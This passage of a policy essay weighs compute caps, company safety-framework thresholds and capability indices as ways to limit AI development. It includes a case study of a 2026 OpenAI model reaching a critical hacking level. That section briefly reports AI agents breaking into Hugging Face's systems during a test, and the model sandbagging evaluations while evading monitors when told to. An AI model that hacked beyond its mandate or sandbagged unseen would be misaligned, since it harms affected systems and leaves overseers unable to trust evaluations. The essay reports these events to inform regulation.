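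This treaty would permit much more than MIRI's, because a large model could go ahead if it passed its tests. But it brings back the difficulty of testing capability. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they cite the British institute's own warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be harmless. A model that answers biology questions well might be no help to a novice trying to make a weapon, as a developer ordered to pause would surely point out. The treaty deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as ControlAI does. If most results are unclear, the treaty becomes a ban above the threshold, much like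 MIRI's.

### The measurements a compute cap still needs

The case for capping computing power is that inspectors only have to count operations and don't need to measure capability. The people who write the limit still need to know something about capability, though often less than they would need to cap capability directly.

To set an initial cap on computing power, regulators need evidence that models below it are not dangerous. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, proposed thresholds for international oversight run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests that the evidence so far does little to narrow the choice. Heim and Koessler say that a regulator who picks 10²⁵ should first conclude that systems like GPT-4 need regulating when assessed with all the tools and further training that developers add. They suggest a margin of about a factor of ten for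 later improvements of this kind.

Judging whether an existing model is dangerous is much easier than forecasting what future models will do or scoring a model on a universal scale, because evaluators can spend months trying to get a finished model to do harm. MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ could rest on this kind of evidence, so it is better supported than Aguirre's 10²⁷, even for readers who think it is needlessly low.

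But the limit doesn't determine how capable the strongest legal system would be. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. They had released many of these for download, and nobody can withdraw the copies. The MIRI treaty lets people go on using existing models, so the strongest legal system would be the best one available on the day the treaty took effect, plus up to 10²³ operations of further training and any tools its users could devise. Every year of delay would make that system more capable, whatever limit the treaty set for new models. Scher and colleagues recognise that states must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, since after that they would have to control the running of models as well. The coalition would therefore need to know whether the best models of the day were already dangerous, and these are the models evaluators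 have had the least time to study.

To revise the compute limit, the coalition needs to know how much ability a given amount of compute produces. The MIRI treaty lets its technical body test models trained within the limits, and the body would not need an absolute scale for this. If new models trained with 10²⁴ operations match older ones that took 3 × 10²⁴, the limit should fall to about a third of its current value. But if a new method cuts the compute needed for programming ability to a third and leaves translation unchanged, officials would have to choose which ability to go by. A cautious official would choose whichever had improved most, and this would work as long as the tests covered it. The technical body would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform much better, since lowering the training limit would not undo those gains.

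These tests would have to convince rival governments. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If either thought the results were ambiguous, or suspected the other of designing the tests to hold back its industry, it could veto the change and the old limit would return.

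Aguirre accepts that this kind of revision may stop working. If algorithms improve enough, he writes, the amount of computation could become largely irrelevant, and governments would then need rules based on risk or capability.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the ban. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, should have years of success at this and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. States should have strong controls against misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project should be ready to build superintelligence. None of these conditions is a capability score, so the coalition might never need one if it kept the whole ban until all of them were met.

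Governments under commercial pressure would probably prefer to raise the limit in steps. Before each step, they would have to predict what the next models could do, and the MIRI authors chose compute because nobody can make that prediction. Alignment researchers would have a related problem. After testing their methods mostly on systems the treaty allowed, they would have to judge whether those methods would work on much more capable systems, without a reliable way to estimate how much more capable those systems would be.

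## The case for setting limits on particular capabilities

Regulators could avoid some of this guesswork by limiting specific abilities, such as designing biological weapons or breaking into well-defended computers. Specialists already know what these abilities look like in people, so they can describe a forbidden level and write tests for it. If evaluators cannot agree on a test for one ability, they can still finish tests for others.

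Supporters of this approach worry most about AI that does AI research. Such a model could help its developer build successors with all the other dangerous abilities, faster than safety researchers and governments could prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a red line that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. This is close to ControlAI's first condition, but people who don't want to ban superintelligence can support it too.

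### From an ability to a required response

AI companies have done most of the work on this approach, in published policies called safety frameworks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and 16 companies agreed to write such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds.

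A company usually starts with a threat model, an account of how its AI could contribute to a catastrophe. It then describes the ability the AI would need, chooses tests for it, and lists the safeguards it must have once a model passes them. OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI needs strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and during development as well if the model reaches the Critical level.

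Companies have tried to define thresholds for AI research by the work AI does and by the speed of the resulting progress. The table lists the versions METR collected in December 2025.

| Company | Threshold for the work AI does | Threshold for the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | AI can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
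| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant (High), or is a superhuman research scientist (Critical) | AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind | AI can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

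OpenAI's speed threshold is the most precise of these. A developer would cross it if a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, took only about four weeks and that pace lasted for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the developer would have built several generations of models before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The measure might help date the start of runaway progress afterward, but a regulator who waited for it would act too late. A superhuman AI research scientist would be an earlier sign, but OpenAI would have to decide what counts as superhuman research.

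### How firm the company thresholds are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the AI company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall is not due to technical difficulty.

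The researchers found that most thresholds were too vague to measure. Companies often refer to "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker is meaningful. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. The companies also gave little reason for setting a threshold at one level instead of another, because none had stated the probability and severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable.

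The promises to stop were weak too. The four highest-scoring companies got 50% for their commitments to halt development if safeguards fell short. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without them. xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version, and its model Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests.

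These grades are partly a matter of opinion. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that developed the standard behind the criteria and helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. They graded documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they graded. The grades are still relevant because regulators would have to enforce the wording of a limit, which is what Stelling and colleagues examined.

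Some of these policies already have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague, because a violation would be hard to prove if the threshold can't be measured. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

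xAI has a measurable rule for biology and chemistry. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. But a developer can meet this target by training a model to refuse. The rule limits what users can easily get from a model, while the model may still have the knowledge.

### METR's threshold for general capability

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. It contains what is probably the closest existing design to a cap on general capability. Under the template, a developer treats its models as safe from catastrophic risk as long as they score below a General Capability Threshold, score below separate thresholds for dangerous abilities, and have not been specially trained on chemical or biological data.

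The General Capability Threshold is a list of ordinary benchmarks with a maximum score for each. METR's examples cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), short factual questions (SimpleQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and small programming tasks (HumanEval). METR leaves the maximum scores blank and gives results from known models to guide the developer, who must choose limits safely below the scores of the best models of early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 85.7% on MMLU, 76.6% on MATH and 91.0% on HumanEval. If a developer set limits of 75%, 60% and 80% on these three benchmarks, a model that scored 70%, 50% and 82% would cross the threshold on HumanEval alone, because a model must stay below every limit.

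With this rule, nobody has to decide how many points in mathematics are worth one point in programming, because the developer never combines the scores. But a model that only writes code could cross a threshold meant for general capability. That matters little for a trigger, but the model's makers would have good reason to object to a ban.

Thresholds for dangerous abilities work the same way. In a test on biology laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o 57.4%, and a developer would set its limit well below both. The developer also uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would push its models past a limit. Suppose its models trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations scored 40%, 52% and 64% on a benchmark. The score rose 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so if the limit is 70%, the developer can expect to reach it at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.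 Every three to six months, it would give an outside auditor its scores and an estimate of when it will cross a limit.

Once a model crosses an initial threshold, the developer switches to tests for specific hazards. It picks tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do, and tries to show that its own model fails them even after serious effort, including training on harmful tasks and access to the best available tools. Before training its leading model further, the developer writes a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next round will not cross a hazard threshold before the necessary safeguards are in place. An outside organisation must approve the safety case. The developer repeats these steps at least every six months, and whenever a model uses four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing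 power. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, it stops further frontier development until it can.

To turn the template into a cap, a regulator would fill in the blanks and replace the extra testing with a prohibition. It would also have to remove the developer's power to change the scores, which the template allows with only an internal committee's approval and two weeks' notice. Like MIRI's compute limit, a threshold at the level of early 2024 would be fairly easy to set, because people already know the models of that period. A cap above today's best models would require benchmarks on which those models still do badly, and the regulator would have no reference scores from models at the limit.

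### Warning signs before a red line

A limit on one dangerous ability can also have several thresholds below it. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes tracking the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. To take over a computer through its web browser, for instance, a model might have to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and combine several such exploits to get out of the browser's protected area. If a model has learned the first two skills, evaluators know that it is close to being able to take over the computer.

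Apollo Research wants developers to report such skills to government AI institutes as soon as they find them, before release. The Frontier Model Forum would start work on a common list, which standards bodies would eventually agree on. This would give companies a shared set of warnings that outsiders could check, which their present thresholds mostly lack.

The warnings depend on the assumption that a model needs the listed skills to gain the dangerous ability. If it can gain that ability by a route nobody thought of, it may never show one of the expected skills. The skills may also appear together, since developers often train a new model for months and test it seriously only near the end. METR's template relies on the same assumption when it treats failure on a prerequisite task as evidence that a model is safe.

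### Limits on AI research

Clymer and colleagues, who work at Chinese and Western institutions, wrote their paper after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They define two thresholds for automated AI research. An AI company crosses the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They argue that by then the company should be able to detect agents that misuse its computers, and should still understand how it trains and tests its systems, even if agents do most of the work.

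The second threshold is crossed when AI agents could rapidly improve AI, for example within a year, until it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do this with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. By that point, companies should promptly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and have security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing their software.

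Neither threshold is ready for a law, and the workshop didn't intend them to be. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action". No company will lay off half its researchers to test whether it has crossed the first threshold, so Clymer and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as the amount of code agents write, the length of the tasks they can do, and what staff think of their help. They offer no metric for the second, because a developer may not be able to tell whether a gradual improvement will continue or level off.

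Anthropic tests whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, and keeps an index of the share of that research led by its model Claude. The test is closer to what worries people, but Anthropic has to estimate how fast its researchers would have gone without AI. The index avoids that estimate, but someone has to judge what counts as leading a piece of work.

AI agents can do a large share of research work without necessarily speeding up progress. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If all this work were equally useful, research would be going four times as fast. But researchers may be waiting for experiments to finish, or using agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. According to a 2026 report by the Institute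 for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its recent Mythos models had risen above the earlier trend. Each of these measures would give a regulator a different answer, and most of the data belong to the companies it would be regulating.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. In response, IFP, which considers the word vague, proposes a definition. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research, or to making existing AI more widely useful. AI could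 still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

The institute wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draw up thresholds in advance, but proposes no numbers itself. It doesn't think the present level of automation justifies acting on such thresholds yet. It makes a good political argument for writing them down. Some opponents of pacing think AI will never speed up research dramatically, so they would lose little by accepting a limit they expect nobody to reach.

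Amodei's proposed legislation contains a rule that needs less measurement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles that include a speed limit on AI improving AI. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Inspectors can count days far more easily than they can estimate acceleration. They would still have to decide which models are capable enough to need the wait, but a mistake would delay a company by two or three months rather than make it lose its model.

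Amodei's safety thresholds could trigger a temporary ban on training or deploying a model whose safeguards have not kept up. An earlier Anthropic draft would have blocked models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An inspector applying that test would have to estimate how people would use the model as well as what it could do.

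### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is the best public example of what happens when a model may have crossed one of these lines. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

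Another reason for caution was that in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a test for a dangerous ability can itself do harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the break-in and the early results on Astra. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a large run until 28 August.

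OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that led the company to decide on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the testers suspected that it had seen some of the answers in training. They built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and separately turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

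Two days later OpenAI released the model with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. A small group of testers got access to those abilities first, with other defenders to follow. The public version refuses many requests for help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

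The threshold worked fairly well as a trigger. OpenAI had written the definition more than a year earlier, and it was clear enough for the company to recognise the ability, announce it and strengthen its safeguards before release. Confirming that the threshold had been crossed took less than four weeks. This supports the claim that people can define and test dangerous abilities one at a time.

It worked less well as a commitment made in advance. Stelling and colleagues had found that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for models at the High level but not for those at the Critical level. When Astra arrived, OpenAI had to work out much of its response while judging whether that response was good enough. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its whole framework and that the new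 monitoring required about 20% more computing power. OpenAI developed the model, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

### If the Critical level had been a cap

A law banning Critical models would have led to a dispute over the evidence. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but its detailed published results concern a browser and an operating system, so a company facing prosecution could argue that two kinds of system do not count as "many". The date of the offence would also have depended on who had the burden of proof. Astra was illegal by 7 August if the developer had to prove that its model was below the Critical threshold, but probably legal until 1 September if the regulator had to prove that it was above.

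OpenAI also had little reason to hide the result. Under its own framework, it could declare the crossing, add safeguards and sell the model. If the same finding had meant deleting Astra, the company would have had a strong reason to stop testing once the results became ambiguous. A working attack would prove that a model has the ability, but a low score would be weak evidence that it doesn't, since the evaluators may have failed to elicit the ability or the model may have sandbagged. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors noticing when testers instructed it to evade them.

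OpenAI also could not easily have left out Astra's hacking ability while keeping its other abilities. The August announcement reported advances in hacking and general programming together, and a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws has much of the skill needed to exploit them. OpenAI's restrictions limit who can use the hacking ability, but anyone who stole the weights could try to remove the model's refusals. To keep the ability itself below the Critical level, a regulator would probably have to limit general programming too, and a limit on hacking would then also limit general models.

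The regulator would also have to intervene before the model existed. OpenAI launched its first model at the High level in February 2026 and had one at the Critical level about seven months later. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since begun to require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and it has held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. These reviews can keep a dangerous model away from users, but to keep OpenAI from building one, the regulator would have had to stop it at GPT-5.6 Sol, which was within the limit, or predict that Sol's successor would exceed it.

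## Whether general capability can be put on one scale

Even a regulator who starts with one dangerous ability, such as hacking, may eventually have to measure general capability. Lewis argues that nobody can yet do this on a proper scale. He accepts that today's measures usually put AI models in the right order, but objects that they don't show how much better one model is than another.

### Order, distance and ratio

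An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may be one second or one minute behind the winner. An interval scale also gives distances, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. Twenty seconds is twice as long as ten seconds, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water.

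Saying that one model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale. Saying that AI is improving faster than it did last year requires an interval scale, and saying that one model is ten times as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

Lewis describes two steps between a test result and the ability people want to measure. Suppose Ann answers six of ten maths questions correctly and Ben answers four. Their teacher infers from the scores how good each is at answering such questions, and from that how good each is at maths. Both inferences are loose, but Ann is still probably better at maths than Ben. It doesn't follow that she is 50% better, although her score is 50% higher. Differences and ratios between scores carry over to ability only if the relationship at each step is almost a law of nature.

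A test can sometimes show how far apart people are in an ability. For example, a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But timing footballers over the same distance tells a coach little about how far apart they are in football skill, because that skill does not rise in proportion to running speed.

Games come closest to giving a ratio scale of ability. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, each player has a strength, and a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Lewis points out that researchers can treat a benchmark as an opponent. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1 against the benchmark, and a model that answers a third correctly has odds of 1 to 2, so the better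 model has twice the strength. This works for chess because being good at chess mostly means winning games. With a benchmark, the result is a ratio scale only for answering that benchmark's questions, and a regulator cares about what the model can do elsewhere.

The same problem affects perplexity, on which OpenAI wants to base its limits. Lewis compares prediction error to the size of a person's vocabulary. Both are exact numbers, but going from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves a learner's command of a language much more than going from 30,000 to 31,000. Time horizons also have a true zero, but if they were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all earlier progress in AI.

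### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI has made the best-known attempt at a single scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The researchers assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a formula from educational testing:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α is the benchmark's sharpness, which sets how quickly scores rise once capability passes difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

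Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how sharpness affects scores by comparing two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a sharpness of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but only by about 13 points for the same increase on ARC-AGI.

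Epoch's software estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and sharpness together, by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The software gives each model a best estimate and a range of plausible values. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, and sets the units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

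Epoch acknowledges that those two numbers are arbitrary, and an earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7. But Epoch's *FAQ* claims that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, but Lewis disputes the claim.

In his example, one model scores 88% on a benchmark and another scores 27%. With a sharpness of 1, the formula places the stronger model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88, and the weaker one 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27. The two models are 3 units apart. A third model that scores 50% is at the benchmark's difficulty, so it is twice as far from the stronger model as from the weaker one.

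The same three scores would give a different ratio under a different curve. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the upper gap would be 38 percentage points and the lower one 23, a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 2. The Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve that climbs quickly from zero and levels off slowly towards 100%, would give a ratio of about 2.7. All three curves put the models in the same order, but the researcher's choice of curve determines the relative size of the gaps between them.

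Epoch chose its curve mainly for simplicity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from the assumption that scores rise roughly in proportion to capability. The logistic curve roughly fits this because it is nearly straight in the middle. Lewis replies that other curves fit benchmark data about as well. Epoch also has to assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and sharpness, which Lewis doubts. Mokken scaling, a method psychologists use, drops this assumption, but it only ranks models and doesn't measure how far apart they are.

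Lewis does not think the choice of curve would change the overall picture much, since models' index scores correlate at about 0.97 with their rank. He is more worried that people write benchmarks to separate the best models of the day, so the scale changes as the models do. He calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 distinguish between models about one and a half times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. Epoch found that progress sped up in 2024, around the time developers released the first models that reason step by step. Benchmark writers were also turning to mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which those models do best. Lewis suspects that this shift explains part of the acceleration, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

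### How far one number goes

An index of general capability makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

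These figures overstate how well the benchmarks agree about today's best models. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. In the same way, height and vocabulary are closely correlated among people aged two to forty, because toddlers are short and know few words, but barely correlated among adults. A regulator enforcing a cap near the frontier would be comparing models of similar capability, on which the benchmarks agree less.

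Other researchers have used factor analysis and related methods to find the single weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one such combination accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, gives 75%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) gives 79.4% for a recent set of leading models, and a standard check against random data supported keeping only one factor. In tests of human intelligence, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

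If a model's general level explains 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores, about a fifth is left unexplained. On a typical benchmark, a model's score would differ from the one its general level predicts by about 0.45 of a standard deviation. If models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error would be 9 points, which can be more than the gap between two rival models.

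The common factor could also come partly from the choice of tests. The researchers who studied 156 models concluded that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and designed new tests of more basic mental skills in response. In the 19-model study, scores on the programming test HumanEval had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. That result may rest on very few models, since the researchers accepted as few as five for each pair of benchmarks.

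Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Burnell and colleagues analysed 34 tasks and found three factors: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Models that were strong in comprehension tended to be fairly strong in the other two (correlations of 0.43 and 0.51). A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this disagreement as a sign that factor analysis isn't ready for AI. The method needs a set of tests that covers nearly every relevant ability, and psychologists took decades to assemble one for people.

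Models can have lopsided abilities even when there is strong evidence for one general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one dimension described 39 benchmarks very well, and named the largest remaining pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* presents separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, to show how the choice of benchmarks changes a model's score. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may have a low general score while being very capable in its own field. If a law capped the general index, a developer could legally build an excellent hacking model that was poor at everything else.

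### Eighteen scales instead of one

One way around these problems is to score the tasks before scoring the models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Each rubric rates how much of one thing a task demands, from level 0 (none) to level 5 and above, and each level has a description and three example questions. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

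Eleven of the rubrics cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which make it harder without demanding more ability. A model may have seen a common question in training, and ten easy sums give more chances for a mistake than one. The researchers also record how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

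A question can be demanding on one scale and undemanding on another. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires understanding that she falsely believes the marble is still there. The question of where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

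The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a shared rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.94 depending on the scale. The ratings also showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. For instance, a civil service exam used as a test of logical reasoning also demands a good deal of several other abilities.

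Once the questions were rated, the researchers measured 15 models. For each ability, they took the questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level, fitted a curve to each model's success rate at each level, and found the level at which the model would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science on this measure. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Counting each of the 699 level 5 questions among them 500 times would have lowered its average to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

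A model's score on these scales depends on its own answers and the ratings of the questions, so it does not change when a rival appears. This is an advantage over the Epoch index. Zhou and colleagues also call their scales ratio scales, with a true zero where a task makes no demand. But the ratings depend on the judgement of people and a language model, and a step from level 1 to 2 may not be the same amount of ability as a step from 4 to 5, so Lewis's objection to distances still applies.

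The researchers give each model a profile of 18 abilities and compare it with the demands of a task. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Comparing averages would wrongly suggest that the model will succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25.

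Each of the 15 models was better at some abilities than others, and their ranking changed from one ability to another. Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step, including quite small ones, did better at logic, quantitative problems, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although the evidence for the last of these comes from only about 300 questions. Whether a large model that knows a great deal is more capable in general than a small one that reasons well may have no answer until somebody decides how much each ability counts.

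Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict if a model would answer a particular question correctly. They scored the predictions by the chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The average score, with more weight on the better models, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.69 on new benchmarks. Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the study, says in its summary *ADeLe* that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, which were the two most predictable models in the study.

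The method did worst on the strongest model in the set, OpenAI's o1, and a cap would most need accurate measurements of the strongest models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the figure for o1 dropped from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's dropped from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still answered many level 5 questions correctly. They propose adding a second rubric that divides level 5 and above into levels 5 to 10. That would help if people could write and rate questions that hard, but a regulator trying to detect superintelligence would need questions at a level no person has reached. The rubrics also leave out robots and images, and mostly leave out work in which a model acts over many steps.

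### Capability and generality

A cap on general capability is meant to limit both the difficulty and the range of the tasks a system can do. José Hernández-Orallo, who helped develop the 18 scales, had already separated the two with other colleagues in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They define generality by how a system's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. A fully general system succeeds at everything up to some level, and the higher that level, the more capable the system is.

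Two AI systems might take a test of 100 tasks, with ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. System A does every task up to level 6 and none above it. System B does six of the ten tasks at every level. Both complete 60 tasks, but A is far more general because it has no gaps below its limit. B can do six of the ten hardest tasks, all of which are beyond A. A regulator who ranked the systems by total score would call them equal, and one who ranked them by generality would worry more about A, although B may be more dangerous.

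The researchers applied their measures to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality do not always go together in individuals. Very specialised systems could be highly capable, and general ones could be weak. In groups with high capability, they rarely found that generality levelled off. Their results depend on how they measure difficulty, and what is difficult for a person may be easy for a machine. If an inspector ranked tasks by how many people can do them, a chess program would seem to succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones, mainly because the ranking reflects difficulty for people.

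### What a cap needs from a scale

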